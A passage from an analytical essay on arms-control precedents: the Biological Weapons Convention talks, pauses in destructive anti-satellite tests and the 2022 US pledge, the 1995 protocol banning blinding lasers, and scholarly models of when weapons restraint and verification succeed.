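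The working group made some progress in August 2026 on a body to review scientific developments, according to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), a commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation in Washington. Delegations remained far apart on trade. Some wanted easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful purposes, while others insisted on their right to refuse exports that might help someone build a weapon. After the session, only five days of negotiation remained to finish the report. When the group met again in Geneva on 7 December, Guterres reminded it in a video message that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

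## Have pauses in satellite-destroying tests limited space weapons?

States can easily check a ban on destructive anti-satellite (ASAT) tests, in which a weapon breaks up an object in orbit. No government can hide such a test, because other countries' radars can count the pieces left in orbit. By contrast, the Soviet Union hid a large biological weapons programme for almost twenty years. ASAT weapons are much harder to identify than the tests, because many are missiles or satellites that also have another purpose.

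### How a missile destroys a satellite

Modern armies use satellites to find targets, guide bombs and relay orders, so their enemies want ways to disable those satellites. One way is to ram them using a "direct-ascent" missile, which climbs from the ground, a ship or an aircraft and releases a small homing vehicle into the satellite's path. The vehicle needs no explosive because a satellite in low orbit travels at about 7.5 kilometres per second, and at that speed each kilogram carries more than six times the energy released by a kilogram of TNT.

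Any country that can shoot down long-range missiles can probably shoot down satellites too. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits*, published in August 2026, a satellite is often the easier target, since it follows a predictable path and the attacker can choose when to strike. A missile can typically lift its payload to an altitude of about half its maximum range, so one with a range of 2,000 kilometres could reach satellites 1,000 kilometres up. Almost no existing interceptor could reach the early-warning satellites that orbit at about 36,000 kilometres.

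The collision leaves hundreds or thousands of fragments, which orbit the Earth and gradually spread out. A piece one centimetre across can wreck a working satellite, whoever owns it, and most pieces that small are impossible to track. Thin air slows the fragments until they fall and burn up. This takes weeks or months at 250 kilometres, but decades or longer above 800, so the height of a test matters at least as much as the number of pieces.

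### The first pause

The Soviet Union began destructive tests in 1968. Its weapon was a satellite that caught up with its target within a few hours and exploded beside it. The last test took place in June 1982. In August 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, told visiting American senators that his country would not be the first to put anti-satellite weapons in space, as long as other states also held back.

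The timing suited Moscow because it had already tested its weapon about twenty times, while the United States was about to start flight-testing a better one, a small missile launched from an F-15 fighter. President Reagan's administration refused to join the pause, arguing that nobody could verify a ban and that the United States needed its own weapon. On 13 September 1985, a missile launched from an F-15 destroyed a working American research satellite.

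In December 1985, Congress imposed the restraint that Reagan had refused, barring tests against objects in space for as long as Moscow refrained from testing. The following year, Reagan threatened to veto a bill that kept the ban, according to *Golden Dome*, an October 2026 commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian research group. The ban survived, and Moscow did not resume testing either, though it had warned that an American test would release it from its promise.

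The Air Force could still fire the missile without targeting a satellite, and in 1986 it twice aimed one at a star to test the heat sensor. But it could not show that the weapon worked reliably against satellites, and costs kept rising. The administration cancelled the programme in early 1988.

This is one of the better cases for a test pause, because the weapon already had funding, military backing and a successful test when Congress intervened. The programme was also over budget, so the ban was probably not the only reason it ended. Neither Andropov's offer nor Gorbachev's later pause in nuclear testing persuaded Reagan, but Andropov's offer gave Congress, which controlled the funding, a condition to write into law.

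Neither government stopped working on space weapons. The ban on testing the F-15 missile did not prevent the United States from crashing two of its own spacecraft together in September 1986, in an experiment for Reagan's missile defence plan. In May 1987 the Soviet Union tried to launch a mock-up of an orbiting laser station, but it fell into the Pacific. The two governments also failed to turn the pause into a treaty. They discussed space weapons in Geneva from 1985, but Moscow wanted limits on Reagan's missile defence plan and he would not accept them.

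### Four tests in fifteen years

For the next twenty years no country destroyed a satellite in a test. China did so in January 2007, and three other states followed. The debris counts below come mainly from the Federation of American Scientists and from the Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* (2025), a briefing by an American space policy group. The heights are approximate.

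| Date | State | Height | Trackable pieces | What became of them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 1985 | United States | 550 km | Almost 300 | All gone by 2008 |
| January 2007 | China | 865 km | More than 3,500 | More than 2,500 still in orbit 18 years later |
| February 2008 | United States | 250 km | About 175 | All gone by the end of 2009 |
| March 2019 | India | 280 km | Hundreds | One left by April 2022 |
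| November 2021 | Russia | 480 km | More than 1,800 | Most burned up within a few years |

China's target was one of its own old weather satellites. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022) counts 16 destructive tests since 1968, which produced more than 6,300 pieces of debris. This test produced more than half of them. According to American officials, China has flown anti-satellite missiles several times since, but it has not destroyed another satellite.

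The American interception in 2008 showed that missile defences can also serve as anti-satellite weapons. A navy ship used a missile defence interceptor with modified software to hit a failed spy satellite shortly before it was due to fall to Earth. The government said that it wanted to destroy a tank of toxic fuel, but many foreign observers suspected a reply to China. Because the satellite was so low, the debris soon fell. India also chose a low target, saying that the debris would fall quickly, but the impact threw some fragments higher than the International Space Station.

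Russia was less careful in its test. The debris forced the seven people aboard the space station, two of them Russian, to shelter in their capsules, and the station had to move to avoid a piece of it in June 2022.

The lack of a treaty mattered mainly because of the debris from China's 2007 test, most of which is still in orbit. A narrow ban on destructive tests might have prevented that debris, but nobody was seriously negotiating one. Even with such a ban, China would probably have developed the missile and tested it without hitting satellites, as it has since 2007. A Soviet-American treaty in the 1980s would not have bound China, which had no such weapon then and acquired good reasons to want one as American forces came to depend on satellites. The treaty that Russia and China proposed in 2008 would not have helped either, because it would have banned weapons placed in orbit but still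 let a country fire a missile from the ground at its own satellite.

### The American pledge of 2022

On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer conduct "destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite (ASAT) missile testing". The Secure World Foundation attributes the decision largely to the Russian test five months earlier. The United States gave up very little, because the pledge mostly put into words what had been American practice since 2008 (Panda and Silverstein 2022, *The U.S. Moratorium on Anti-Satellite Missile Tests Is a Welcome Shift*).

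Canada joined in May, and five more countries, including Japan, Germany and Britain, followed by the end of October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). On 7 December the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on all states to make the same commitment. China and Russia voted against, and India abstained. By January 2025, 37 countries besides the United States had made the pledge.

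Most of those countries had no such missile to test. Japan is an exception, since its navy has interceptors of the same family as the one the United States used in 2008. Of the four states that have destroyed satellites with missiles, only the United States has joined.

Sooi (2023), in *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests*, interviewed officials from nine countries about why their governments voted as they did on the resolution. Opponents gave very similar reasons. They thought the resolution was too narrow, wanted a binding treaty first, and distrusted a proposal from a country that had already done its own tests. Some supporters also thought it was too narrow but voted for it anyway. For some governments, relations with Washington seem to have mattered more than the text. The Central African Republic voted for the draft and then against the final resolution. Some developing countries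 had not made the pledge because they lacked the legal and technical expertise to judge what it would commit them to.

The complaint about narrowness is fair, as a list of what the pledge permits makes clear.

| Activity | Does the pledge forbid it? |
| --- | --- |
| Testing a missile launched from Earth by destroying a satellite | Yes |
| Developing, building and deploying such missiles | No |
| Firing one at an empty point or a simulated target in space, or missing | No |
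| Using the same interceptor to shoot down a ballistic missile | No |
| Destroying an enemy's satellite in a war | No |
| Destroying a satellite with a weapon that is already in orbit | No |
| Jamming, blinding or hacking satellites | No |
| Placing weapons in orbit | No, though the 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction there |

Before November 2021, Russia had tested its missile several times against simulated targets, and none of those tests would have broken the pledge. The Soviet tests of 1968 to 1982 would not have broken it either, because they used a weapon that attacked from orbit.

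### The effect on debris

By early December 2026, no country had destroyed a satellite with a missile for five years. This is not much evidence that pledges prevent such tests, particularly since Russia, China and India have not made one. An even longer gap, of eleven years, separated the American interception of 2008 from the Indian test of 2019, when no country had made a pledge.

A more likely explanation is that the tests have become less useful and more harmful to the country that runs them. The Federation of American Scientists argues that rivals already know roughly what each other's interceptors can do, and that a country can test its own against missiles or in simulations. Debris also threatens the tester's own satellites, which matters increasingly to China because it has a space station and is launching large fleets of satellites into low orbit. If this argument is right, China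 has reasons to avoid repeating its 2007 test, whatever it thinks of the American pledge.

The Lowy Institute reports the military objection that commanders will find it hard to trust a weapon they can never test destructively. This is a serious problem for a country trying to build its first such weapon, but less serious for the four states that have already hit a satellite, whose tests have caused the damage.

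The pledge probably makes another test more embarrassing, since 155 governments have voted for a rule against such tests. Even a small reduction in the chance of a test has some value, because a single test can leave thousands of fragments in orbit for decades. The United States also gives up almost nothing by making the pledge.

### Weapons in orbit

Any effect on weapons is much harder to find. The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (April 2026) described work in 13 countries on ways to attack or disrupt satellites. In wars, armies have used only methods that leave the satellite intact, such as jamming. The pledge did not cause them to substitute these methods for destructive ones. Jamming is reversible and often hard to trace, so armies had good reasons to prefer it long before 2022. Panda and Silverstein expected the United States to seek new weapons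 of this kind for the same reasons.

Other substitutes operate in orbit. Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test*, list robotic arms that could break a satellite or tow it away, sprays that could cloud its lenses, and ramming. In 2022 one Chinese satellite grappled another and moved it out of its orbit. A spacecraft that can do this may be there to clear debris or refuel other satellites, and its owner does not have to disclose its purpose. Raju (2026), in *Space security governance*, notes that no explicit rule requires states to keep their spacecraft a certain distance apart or give notice of a close approach. She also warns against reading too much into these manoeuvres. When American officials said in 2025 that China was practising "dogfighting" in space, all five spacecraft involved were Chinese, and their movements did not prove that they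 were preparing for combat.

On 14 September 2026 the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, said for the first time that the United States has weapons in orbit. He did not say what they were. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell thought they were probably jammers, according to *U.S. faces global criticism after deploying weapons in space* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. On 15 September the head of the Space Force, General Douglas Schiess, said the weapons could defend American forces against "space-enabled attacks". The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026) takes this to mean that the United States might disable another country's satellites when they are helping to attack American troops.

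Six weeks later, in late October, China fired a weapon from a satellite. Reuters reported on 4 December that the target was a missile launched from Earth, and Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, publicly confirmed the orbital weapon's use the next day. *New Details On China's Orbital Missile Interceptor Test From America's Top Commander* (Altman, 2026) identifies the satellite as Shiyan-33. It is unclear whether the interceptor hit anything, or even whether the missile was its target, since Paparo said China had launched a missile to disguise the test. Two of Reuters' sources said the test left no dangerous debris. *China's 'brazen' weapon test lifts veil on space warfare, US admiral says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry did not answer questions about the test.

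Even if China had made the 2022 pledge, the test would not have broken it, because the weapon came from orbit and no satellite was destroyed. The test is much less consistent with the treaty that China and Russia have promoted for years, which would ban weapons in orbit.

Meink said on 5 December that the United States and its allies had held back from developing space weapons for years, hoping others would do the same, but changed course because Chinese tests kept increasing. China's tests go back two decades, which gives his account some support. But he was also trying to win money for Golden Dome, President Trump's missile defence plan, and told Reuters that he spent more time on it than on anything else. Trump ordered work on interceptors in orbit in January 2025, almost two years before the Chinese test. China had its own reasons to follow, but Meink's September announcement cannot have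 prompted its launch, because the satellite was already in orbit.

Despite the pauses in testing, countries still disagree about binding rules on space weapons. The United States (2025) told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that proposals for such rules were "unverifiable, hypocritical". That autumn only the United States and Israel voted against the yearly resolution on preventing an arms race in space. In July 2026 American diplomats offered a UN working group seven voluntary rules for behaviour in orbit, none of which mentioned the pledge on missile tests. Their objection to banning technologies is reasonable, because a satellite that can repair another can also disable it. But it does not apply to a ban on destructive tests, which inspectors could verify simply by counting the debris. The Lowy Institute concludes that each side offers binding rules only where it would give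 up little.

Even a treaty would not remove every threat to satellites. Russia is a party to a treaty that forbids placing nuclear weapons in orbit, but American officials have accused it since 2024 of developing one to use against satellites. In November 2026, German media reported that Russia might be close to deploying such a weapon. Radiation from a nuclear explosion in orbit could disable satellites belonging to many countries at once.

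As of early December 2026, no American official had withdrawn the pledge, but Congress has never made it law, and a president could drop it at any time. The United States may not need to drop it, because Golden Dome's interceptors would fire from orbit, and a test that destroyed a satellite that way would not be a direct-ascent test. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that states consider extending the pledge to every test that creates debris, however the weapon is launched. Radars could detect violations of that broader pledge just as easily. It would have covered the Soviet weapon of 1968, but it would still permit jammers, lasers and interceptors that miss.

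## Did the 1995 ban keep blinding lasers off the battlefield?

There is no well-documented case of an army permanently blinding enemy soldiers with a laser weapon since October 1995, when governments banned lasers designed for that purpose. It is less clear how much the ban contributed to this. Compliance is also much harder to check than with a ban on destructive satellite tests, because nobody can tell what a laser is for by looking at it, and the protocol has no inspectors.

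### How a laser blinds

Lasers are dangerous to the eye because its lens focuses visible and near-infrared light onto a tiny spot on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back. This raises the energy per unit of area by a factor of about 100,000, according to *United States, Memorandum of Law* (1988), a legal opinion by US Army lawyers that the International Committee of the Red Cross reprints. The resulting burn is permanent. Binoculars and gunsights make the injury worse because they gather more light. Goggles can block one known wavelength, but engineers can build a laser that emits several at once.

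Armies began using lasers in the 1960s to measure the distance to targets, and later used them to guide bombs. Many of these devices work at wavelengths that can burn the retina, so a rangefinder and a blinding weapon may differ mainly in what soldiers do with them. There is also no clear technical line between dazzling and blinding because, as Doswald-Beck points out, a laser that blinds someone temporarily at one distance will blind permanently at a shorter one.

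### Two weapons close to production

In the mid-1970s, American companies began developing lasers to attack eyes and optical sensors. *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters, 1996) cites an estimate that the United States had spent more than $400 million on them by 1995 without fully fielding any. Two models, the vehicle-mounted Stingray and the hand-held Dazer, went to the Gulf War in 1991, but troops never used them. Britain had put dazzling lasers on some warships in the early 1980s and later withdrew them.

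Lasers had also injured people before the ban. In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to harm each other's forces with lasers in peacetime. That autumn, before the agreement took effect, American aircrews reported four laser incidents involving Soviet ships, including one that injured a crew member's eyes. According to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), US military medical intelligence also thought it "highly probable" that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s. If that is right, the ban came after some use in battle, contrary to the usual claim, but before wide use.

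In the spring of 1995 the Chinese state company Norinco offered a tripod-mounted laser, the ZM-87, at an arms fair in the Philippines. The sales leaflet listed among the weapon's main uses "to injure or dizzy the eyes of an enemy combatant".

The American equivalent was the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), which soldiers would mount on an M16 rifle. The army said it could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet. On 31 August 1995 the army awarded Lockheed Sanders a $16.8 million contract for 50 prototypes and 25 low-power training units. It planned to buy about 2,500 in all, at up to $100,000 each. *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995) gives a smaller first order of 20 units for $12 million. By either account, the LCMS was further along than any earlier American laser of this kind.

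### From science fiction to a draft

Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to Arkin. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare it illegal to use laser weapons against people. A few interested governments opposed the draft, and most of the others thought such weapons were science fiction. Sweden raised the subject at the United Nations over the next two years, also without success.

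The ICRC then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. The first two dealt with the technology and its effects on the eye. The third compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a ban kept saying it was better to be blinded than killed. At the fourth, 37 officials from 22 countries could not agree whether existing law already prohibited blinding people with lasers, but most of them wanted a new rule.

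US Army lawyers decided in 1988 that blinding soldiers with lasers was lawful. They argued that shell fragments and bullets also blind people and often kill them, so a laser was the more humane weapon. They also thought a ban would be inconsistent, because a rangefinder aimed at a tank could still lawfully blind the soldiers riding on it, while a laser could not be aimed at a soldier walking ten metres away.

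Supporters of a ban answered the first argument well. Conventional weapons kill only about a quarter of the people they hit, and about half of wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days, but blinded soldiers never do. Human Rights Watch added that troops would probably shoot at the people they had just blinded. The second argument is weaker than it looks, because the laws of war often permit a harm as a side effect even though they forbid it as a goal.

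The ban was negotiated at a conference that most governments had wanted to limit to landmines. France had asked for the conference in 1993 to review the CCW, and Sweden pressed those governments until they left room for new protocols. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol on lasers, and only the United States opposed it outright. President Clinton wrote to members of Congress in February that discussing lasers might distract negotiators from landmines.

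### The Pentagon changes its mind

In September 1994 the ICRC published a brochure titled *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918 … Lasers 1990s?*, with a picture of gassed soldiers on the cover. In May 1995 Human Rights Watch described ten American laser programmes, several of them previously unknown to the public. In July, 51 members of Congress asked the defence secretary, William Perry, to prohibit deliberate blinding.

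On 1 September, the day after the army awarded the LCMS contract, Perry announced that the Pentagon now prohibited using lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support a treaty. Human Rights Watch reasonably suspected that he had chosen the words to protect the LCMS and every other existing programme, but the Pentagon ordered an end to the LCMS on 5 October, while delegates in Vienna were finishing the treaty text. A spokesman said Perry wanted the United States to lead by giving up such weapons.

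China had said little before the conference, and nobody was sure what it would do. On the second day its delegate said China was ready to negotiate, and China later objected that a German proposal was too weak.

### Four short articles

The committee chairman, Wolfgang Hoffmann of Germany, set aside only four half-days for lasers. Delegates started from a draft written in January, and a few of the states most concerned settled the hardest parts among themselves on 3 October.

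| Subject | January draft | Final protocol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapon | Lasers "primarily designed to blind" | Lasers specifically designed to blind permanently, even as one function among several |
| Blinding people with other lasers | Prohibited as a method of warfare | States must take "all feasible precautions" to avoid it |
| Whose eyes | No limit | The naked eye, or an eye with glasses or contact lenses |
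| Production | Prohibited, but not agreed | Not mentioned |
| Transfer | Not mentioned | Prohibited |
| Accidental blinding | Exempt | Exempt, including by lasers used against optical equipment |

Article 1 prohibits using laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". The French delegation had understood "specifically designed" to mean designed only for blinding, which would have let a manufacturer escape the ban by adding a second use. The American delegation disagreed, and the ICRC persuaded the others to write the American reading into the text. The article also forbids giving or selling the weapons to anyone. Austria had argued that a party might otherwise supply them to a country outside the treaty.

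Article 2 requires states to take precautions, such as training their troops, when they use other lasers. The January draft would have prohibited the act of blinding. Britain and the United States feared that a soldier who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder could face war crimes charges. The German delegation replied that soldiers were more likely to be victims of blinding lasers than defendants, but the British and American objection prevailed, and Article 2 put the duty on governments instead of soldiers.

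The largest loophole is in Article 3, which exempts blinding that happens as a side effect of legitimate laser use, including use "against optical equipment". A laser can disable a camera without hurting anyone, but if a soldier aims one at a man with binoculars, the beam passes through the glass and burns his eyes. Doswald-Beck argues that this is deliberate blinding and that the exemption cannot cover it. Her reading is sensible, though the text also gives some support to the opposite reading.

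Article 4 defines permanent blindness as incurable and seriously disabling loss of sight. It counts vision worse than 20/200 as seriously disabling, meaning a person cannot see at 20 feet what most people can see at 200. An eye specialist told delegates that this test suits cataracts, which blur vision, better than lasers, which destroy patches of the retina. Some delegations still wanted a numerical threshold, and one said its weapons designers needed it. The test also measures both eyes together, so a soldier who loses sight in only one eye does not count as blind under the protocol.

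### What the wording gained and gave away

The laser protocol covers any laser built to blind people, whatever its wavelength, power or shape. New designs are therefore included, which avoids the mistake of the 1899 ban on gas shells. The wording also let armies keep their rangefinders and bomb-guidance systems, and it is hard to imagine the United States or Britain accepting a protocol that endangered those devices.

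The drawback, as with the biological convention, was that compliance depends heavily on what a government says a weapon is for. Army lawyers had written in 1994 that a ban on weapons intended solely to blind would not affect the LCMS, because its main purpose was to disrupt optical devices and any effect on people was "ancillary". The final text is stricter than that, but the army could still have argued that the LCMS targeted only optics. The weapon that most alarmed campaigners might therefore have survived the protocol if Perry had not cancelled it.

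In a preliminary analysis dated 1 November 1995, W. Hays Parks, a US Army lawyer who had also prepared the 1988 opinion, wrote that the conference had banned only blinding on a large scale and had not made it illegal to blind an individual soldier. Two members of Congress complained, and Perry rejected that interpretation in May 1996. He added that the Pentagon did not intend to spend money on weapons it could not use, although the protocol allowed research and production.

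### The record since 1995

The protocol adopted by the CCW Review Conference came into force on 30 July 1998. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* lists 111 parties to it, including China, Russia, Israel and the United States. Iran and North Korea have not joined even the parent convention. The United States ratified the protocol only in 2009, more than thirteen years after it cancelled the LCMS, so no legal obligation forced the cancellation.

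The Chinese record is less clear. In 1996 Doswald-Beck saw signs that Norinco had withdrawn its laser from sale, but according to later reports the company kept making the ZM-87 until about 2000 and built only roughly two dozen. In December 2015 the Chinese army's newspaper described several hand-held "blinding" lasers for use at short range or against night-vision equipment. China could argue that these lasers only dazzle people or damage equipment, and outsiders have no way to check.

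Lasers have injured people or troubled crews several times since the ban.

| Date | Place | Reported incident | Reported harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 1997 | Off Washington State | A laser hit two men in a Canadian helicopter photographing a Russian merchant ship | Eye injuries to both; investigators could not trace the source to the ship |
| 2003 | Korean border | Two American helicopters detected a laser, possibly a North Korean ZM-87 | None |
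| 2008–09 | Iraq | American troops accidentally hit their own side with green dazzlers | Eye injuries to 14 soldiers in one command, one of whom lost the sight of an eye |
| 2018 | Djibouti | American pilots reported lasers from near a Chinese base | Minor injuries to two airmen; China denied responsibility |
| February 2023 | South China Sea | A Chinese coast guard ship aimed a laser at a Philippine one | Temporary blindness among the crew, according to the Philippines |
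| November 2025 | North of Scotland | Britain accused a Russian ship of aiming lasers at its pilots | None reported |

None of these incidents clearly broke the protocol. Most took place in peacetime, and the protocol was written for armed conflict. None involved a laser that investigators could show was designed to blind permanently. An army or coast guard can therefore use lasers to harass people without violating the ban, and a victim will find it very hard to prove what the operator intended.

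Dazzlers have spread widely. American troops in Iraq began using them around 2006 to warn drivers approaching checkpoints. This gave soldiers an option to try before opening fire and probably saved some lives. But accidents among American soldiers confirmed the old warning that a device meant to dazzle can cause lasting eye damage at close range.

High-energy lasers, which burn through their targets, are also entering service. The US Navy put one on a ship in 2014, and Israel used lasers to shoot down drones in 2024. These weapons are legal because governments design them to destroy machines, but even a reflection from the beam might injure someone's eyes. The precautions in Article 2 therefore matter more now than they did in 1995, when rangefinders were the main concern.

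### Why governments accepted the ban

The best single explanation for why blinding lasers stayed off the battlefield is that they had little military use. A laser needs a clear line of sight, smoke and dust weaken the beam, and the operator may not be able to tell whether it has hit anyone. Guided missiles could already destroy most of the same targets from farther away. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that "there were no ascertainable military requirements" for it. Commanders in the field had doubts too. When American forces took experimental lasers to Somalia in early 1995, Lieutenant General Anthony Zinni forbade his troops to use them for dazzling.

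However, much of the evidence that the lasers had little military value comes from people who wanted a ban. Human Rights Watch argued in 1995 that the lasers would add little, and Peters was its consultant. Parts of the armed forces wanted the weapon. The army had planned a $275 million programme, and the Marine Corps had a formally approved requirement for a laser weapon. But the Pentagon's leaders did not consider it useful enough to defend when doing so became embarrassing.

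The comparison with gas helped create that embarrassment. Blindness from gas was one of the best-known images of the First World War, and it helped people picture an injury that no laser had yet inflicted on a large scale. The Swedish general Bengt Anderberg and two co-authors had made a similar appeal in 1992, noting that many countries still executed criminals but none blinded them. Such arguments seem to have worked best on governments without laser programmes, which lost nothing by agreeing. The United States still opposed a protocol four months after the gas brochure appeared, and changed its policy only after Human Rights Watch exposed its programmes and Congress intervened.

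Timing also helped, but acting early was not enough. The Swedish and Swiss proposal failed in 1986 because few governments believed the weapon was a real prospect. By 1995 they could see from Norinco's leaflet and the LCMS what they were banning, and no army yet had thousands of the weapons or had trained its troops to rely on them. If the conference had met five years later, Pentagon officials might have had to take the LCMS away from units that already used it.

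The protocol won consensus because it exempted useful lasers such as rangefinders, but the exemption does not explain why armies have since refrained from using blinding weapons. Twelve of the thirteen countries that spoke at an early meeting favoured a ban, and many insisted on protecting rangefinders. Without that protection, the United States and Britain would probably have blocked the text.

### Would the weapon have spread anyway?

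The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014) says the ban "prevented the mass proliferation of blinding laser weapons". This is probably too strong. The army was due to review the LCMS again in early 1997 before starting full production, and the Pentagon had already cancelled two earlier laser weapons in the 1980s. Even if the LCMS had passed, 2,500 units would have been few for an army of about half a million soldiers.

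Some spread still seems likely. The Pentagon believed in 1995 that Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria wanted to turn commercial lasers into weapons against eyes and sensors, and Norinco was ready to sell a finished product. If the United States had fielded the LCMS, it could hardly have asked China to stop exporting the ZM-87, and other armies would have had a reason to buy or copy one of the two weapons. Lasers have become much cheaper and smaller since 1995, so the cost and weight that discouraged buyers then would matter less today.

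For about thirty years, the ban and Perry's decision have probably kept a modest number of armies from equipping some of their troops with blinding lasers. Human Rights Watch (2015) presents the ban as a model for autonomous weapons, but Crootof (2015) disputes this in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*. As far as anyone knows, armies did not use the time to develop a better blinding weapon in secret. They instead bought dazzlers and drone-killing lasers, which the protocol allows and most of them wanted more.

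## Which conditions made delay valuable?

Governments banned gas shells in 1899 and blinding lasers in 1995, before any army relied on either weapon. German troops were using gas within sixteen years, but nobody has documented an army breaking the laser ban in the more than thirty years since it was adopted. Acting early therefore cannot explain the difference.

A delay is valuable if it prevents harm or leads to a lasting rule, and if the waiting state can tolerate the disadvantages of waiting. Scholars of arms control have mostly studied why states accept limits on a weapon and keep to them. Compliance alone does not make a delay valuable, since a ban on a weapon that no government wanted can hold perfectly and achieve nothing.

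### How much governments want the weapon

Watts, an American law professor, reviewed attempts to regulate weapons from the medieval crossbow to cluster bombs, and identified six features that seem to affect how easily a weapon can be restricted.

| Feature | Effect on regulation | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effectiveness | States rarely give up a weapon that works very well | Nuclear weapons |
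| Novelty | Mixed | States accepted early limits on bombing from the air but resisted limits on submarines |
| Deployment | A weapon is easier to ban before many armies have it | Blinding lasers |
| Medical compatibility | States more readily ban weapons whose wounds field hospitals cannot treat | Fragments that X-rays cannot detect |
| Disruptiveness | Weapons that threaten the existing order of military power usually escape control | The crossbow, which threatened mounted nobles |
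| Notoriety | Public disgust helps a ban | Landmines |

Watts thinks effectiveness is probably the most important of these, and he distinguishes two kinds. Some weapons reach enemies that little else can. Incendiary weapons, for example, can kill soldiers deep inside a fortified position. Despite the terrible suffering these weapons cause and long campaigns against them, governments have refused to give them up and have agreed only to restrict their use near civilians. Other weapons offer the prospect of winning the whole war, as the atomic bomb did in 1945. Gas did not win the First World War for anyone, and states soon agreed to ban its use.

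He accepts that politics, timing, or even the personalities at a conference can matter more than anything about the weapon itself. He also points out that rules on how armies use a weapon may succeed even where a total ban would fail.

Lamberth and Scharre also start from the idea that states weigh a weapon's military utility against its "horribleness", which covers the suffering it causes, the danger to civilians and the risk of setting off an arms race or a war. Utility usually counts for more, but states can give up a weapon that is still useful. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, an earlier and longer version of the study, point out that the mere threat of gas forces the enemy to fight in masks, which make it hard to see, breathe and shoot straight. Most states have given up gas anyway, partly because they expected an enemy to use it in return.

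A weapon's military utility depends on what rivals have. A government may badly want a weapon if it expects its rival to build one, but have much less use for it if neither side does. A delay that covers both sides can therefore reduce demand for the weapon more easily than a renunciation by one side can.

### Rules that armies can keep

Governments may want a limit but be unable to make one work. Lamberth and Scharre argue that states must know exactly what the rule forbids, be able to obey it in war, and have some way to check whether others are obeying it. It also helps if only a few states have to agree.

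The submarine rules of the early twentieth century failed because submarine crews could not safely obey them. The law required a submarine to surface, give warning and take a merchant ship's crew aboard before sinking it. German captains tried to do this early in the First World War, but a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship.

Total bans avoid some of this trouble because soldiers do not have to judge whether an exception applies. Complicated rules have worked mainly in peacetime and between two parties, as in the American and Soviet missile treaties. A ban's success also depends on which states join. Scharre and Lamberth cite Rebecca Crootof's point that a ban is hardly a success if most of the world ratifies it but the states that make or use the weapon do not. The 2022 pledge against destructive anti-satellite tests has this weakness, since China, India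 and Russia have not made it.

### Seeing a breach in time

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that rivals often pay for an arms race, even when both would be better off agreeing to avoid it, because the inspections needed to rule out cheating would also expose a state's weaknesses. In its account, fear of cheating is an incomplete explanation, since a state could always prove its good faith by letting inspectors go anywhere. An agreement must therefore reveal cheating without helping the other side attack.

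They work this out in a model with two states, one of which might secretly build a weapon while the other watches. In each period the secret programme costs *k* and has a probability λ of success. If it has not yet succeeded, the watching state detects it with probability τ. *S* stands for everything the two states save by avoiding a war or an arms race, and *G* for how much better off the cheater would be with the weapon than if it were caught and punished. When both states care about the next period almost as much as the present one, an agreement can hold without inspectors if

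[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

The left side is what the cheater risks losing, multiplied by the chance that the other state finds out, either by detecting the programme or when the finished weapon appears, and the right side is what the cheater expects to gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *S* is 20, *G* is 50 and *k* is too small to matter. If the secret programme has a 10 percent chance of success in each period, the other state needs about a 17 percent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success doubles to 20 percent, the required chance of detection rises to about 38 percent.

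Checks on compliance must be better when cheating would bring a larger or quicker advantage. Battleships were easy to monitor because they took years to build in open shipyards, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of a new one. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships without inspectors, and Coe and Vaynman credit them with holding back naval competition until the mid-1930s.

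The same governments failed to limit aircraft because factories could quickly switch from civilian planes to bombers. Checking for this would have required inspectors, and British officials did not want anyone to discover how few military supplies they had. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard" to France, which was relying on Britain's promise of protection.

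Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but Saddam Hussein still obstructed inspections of his palaces and of the office in charge of his personal security. Coe and Vaynman argue that he feared the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow him. American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons, which contributed to the 2003 Iraq War.

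How much an inspection reveals beyond what it is meant to check depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies, nearly all of them dual use to some degree. It rates each by how easily outsiders can tell its military form from its civilian one, and by how many other military and civilian activities depend on it. If a technology is used widely, an inspector checking one item will also see much else.

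| | Used for a few purposes | Used throughout the armed forces or the economy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to tell from the civilian version | Long-range missiles since 1970: treaties with several kinds of checks | Warships and aircraft: treaties that relied on intelligence or restricted inspectors' movements |
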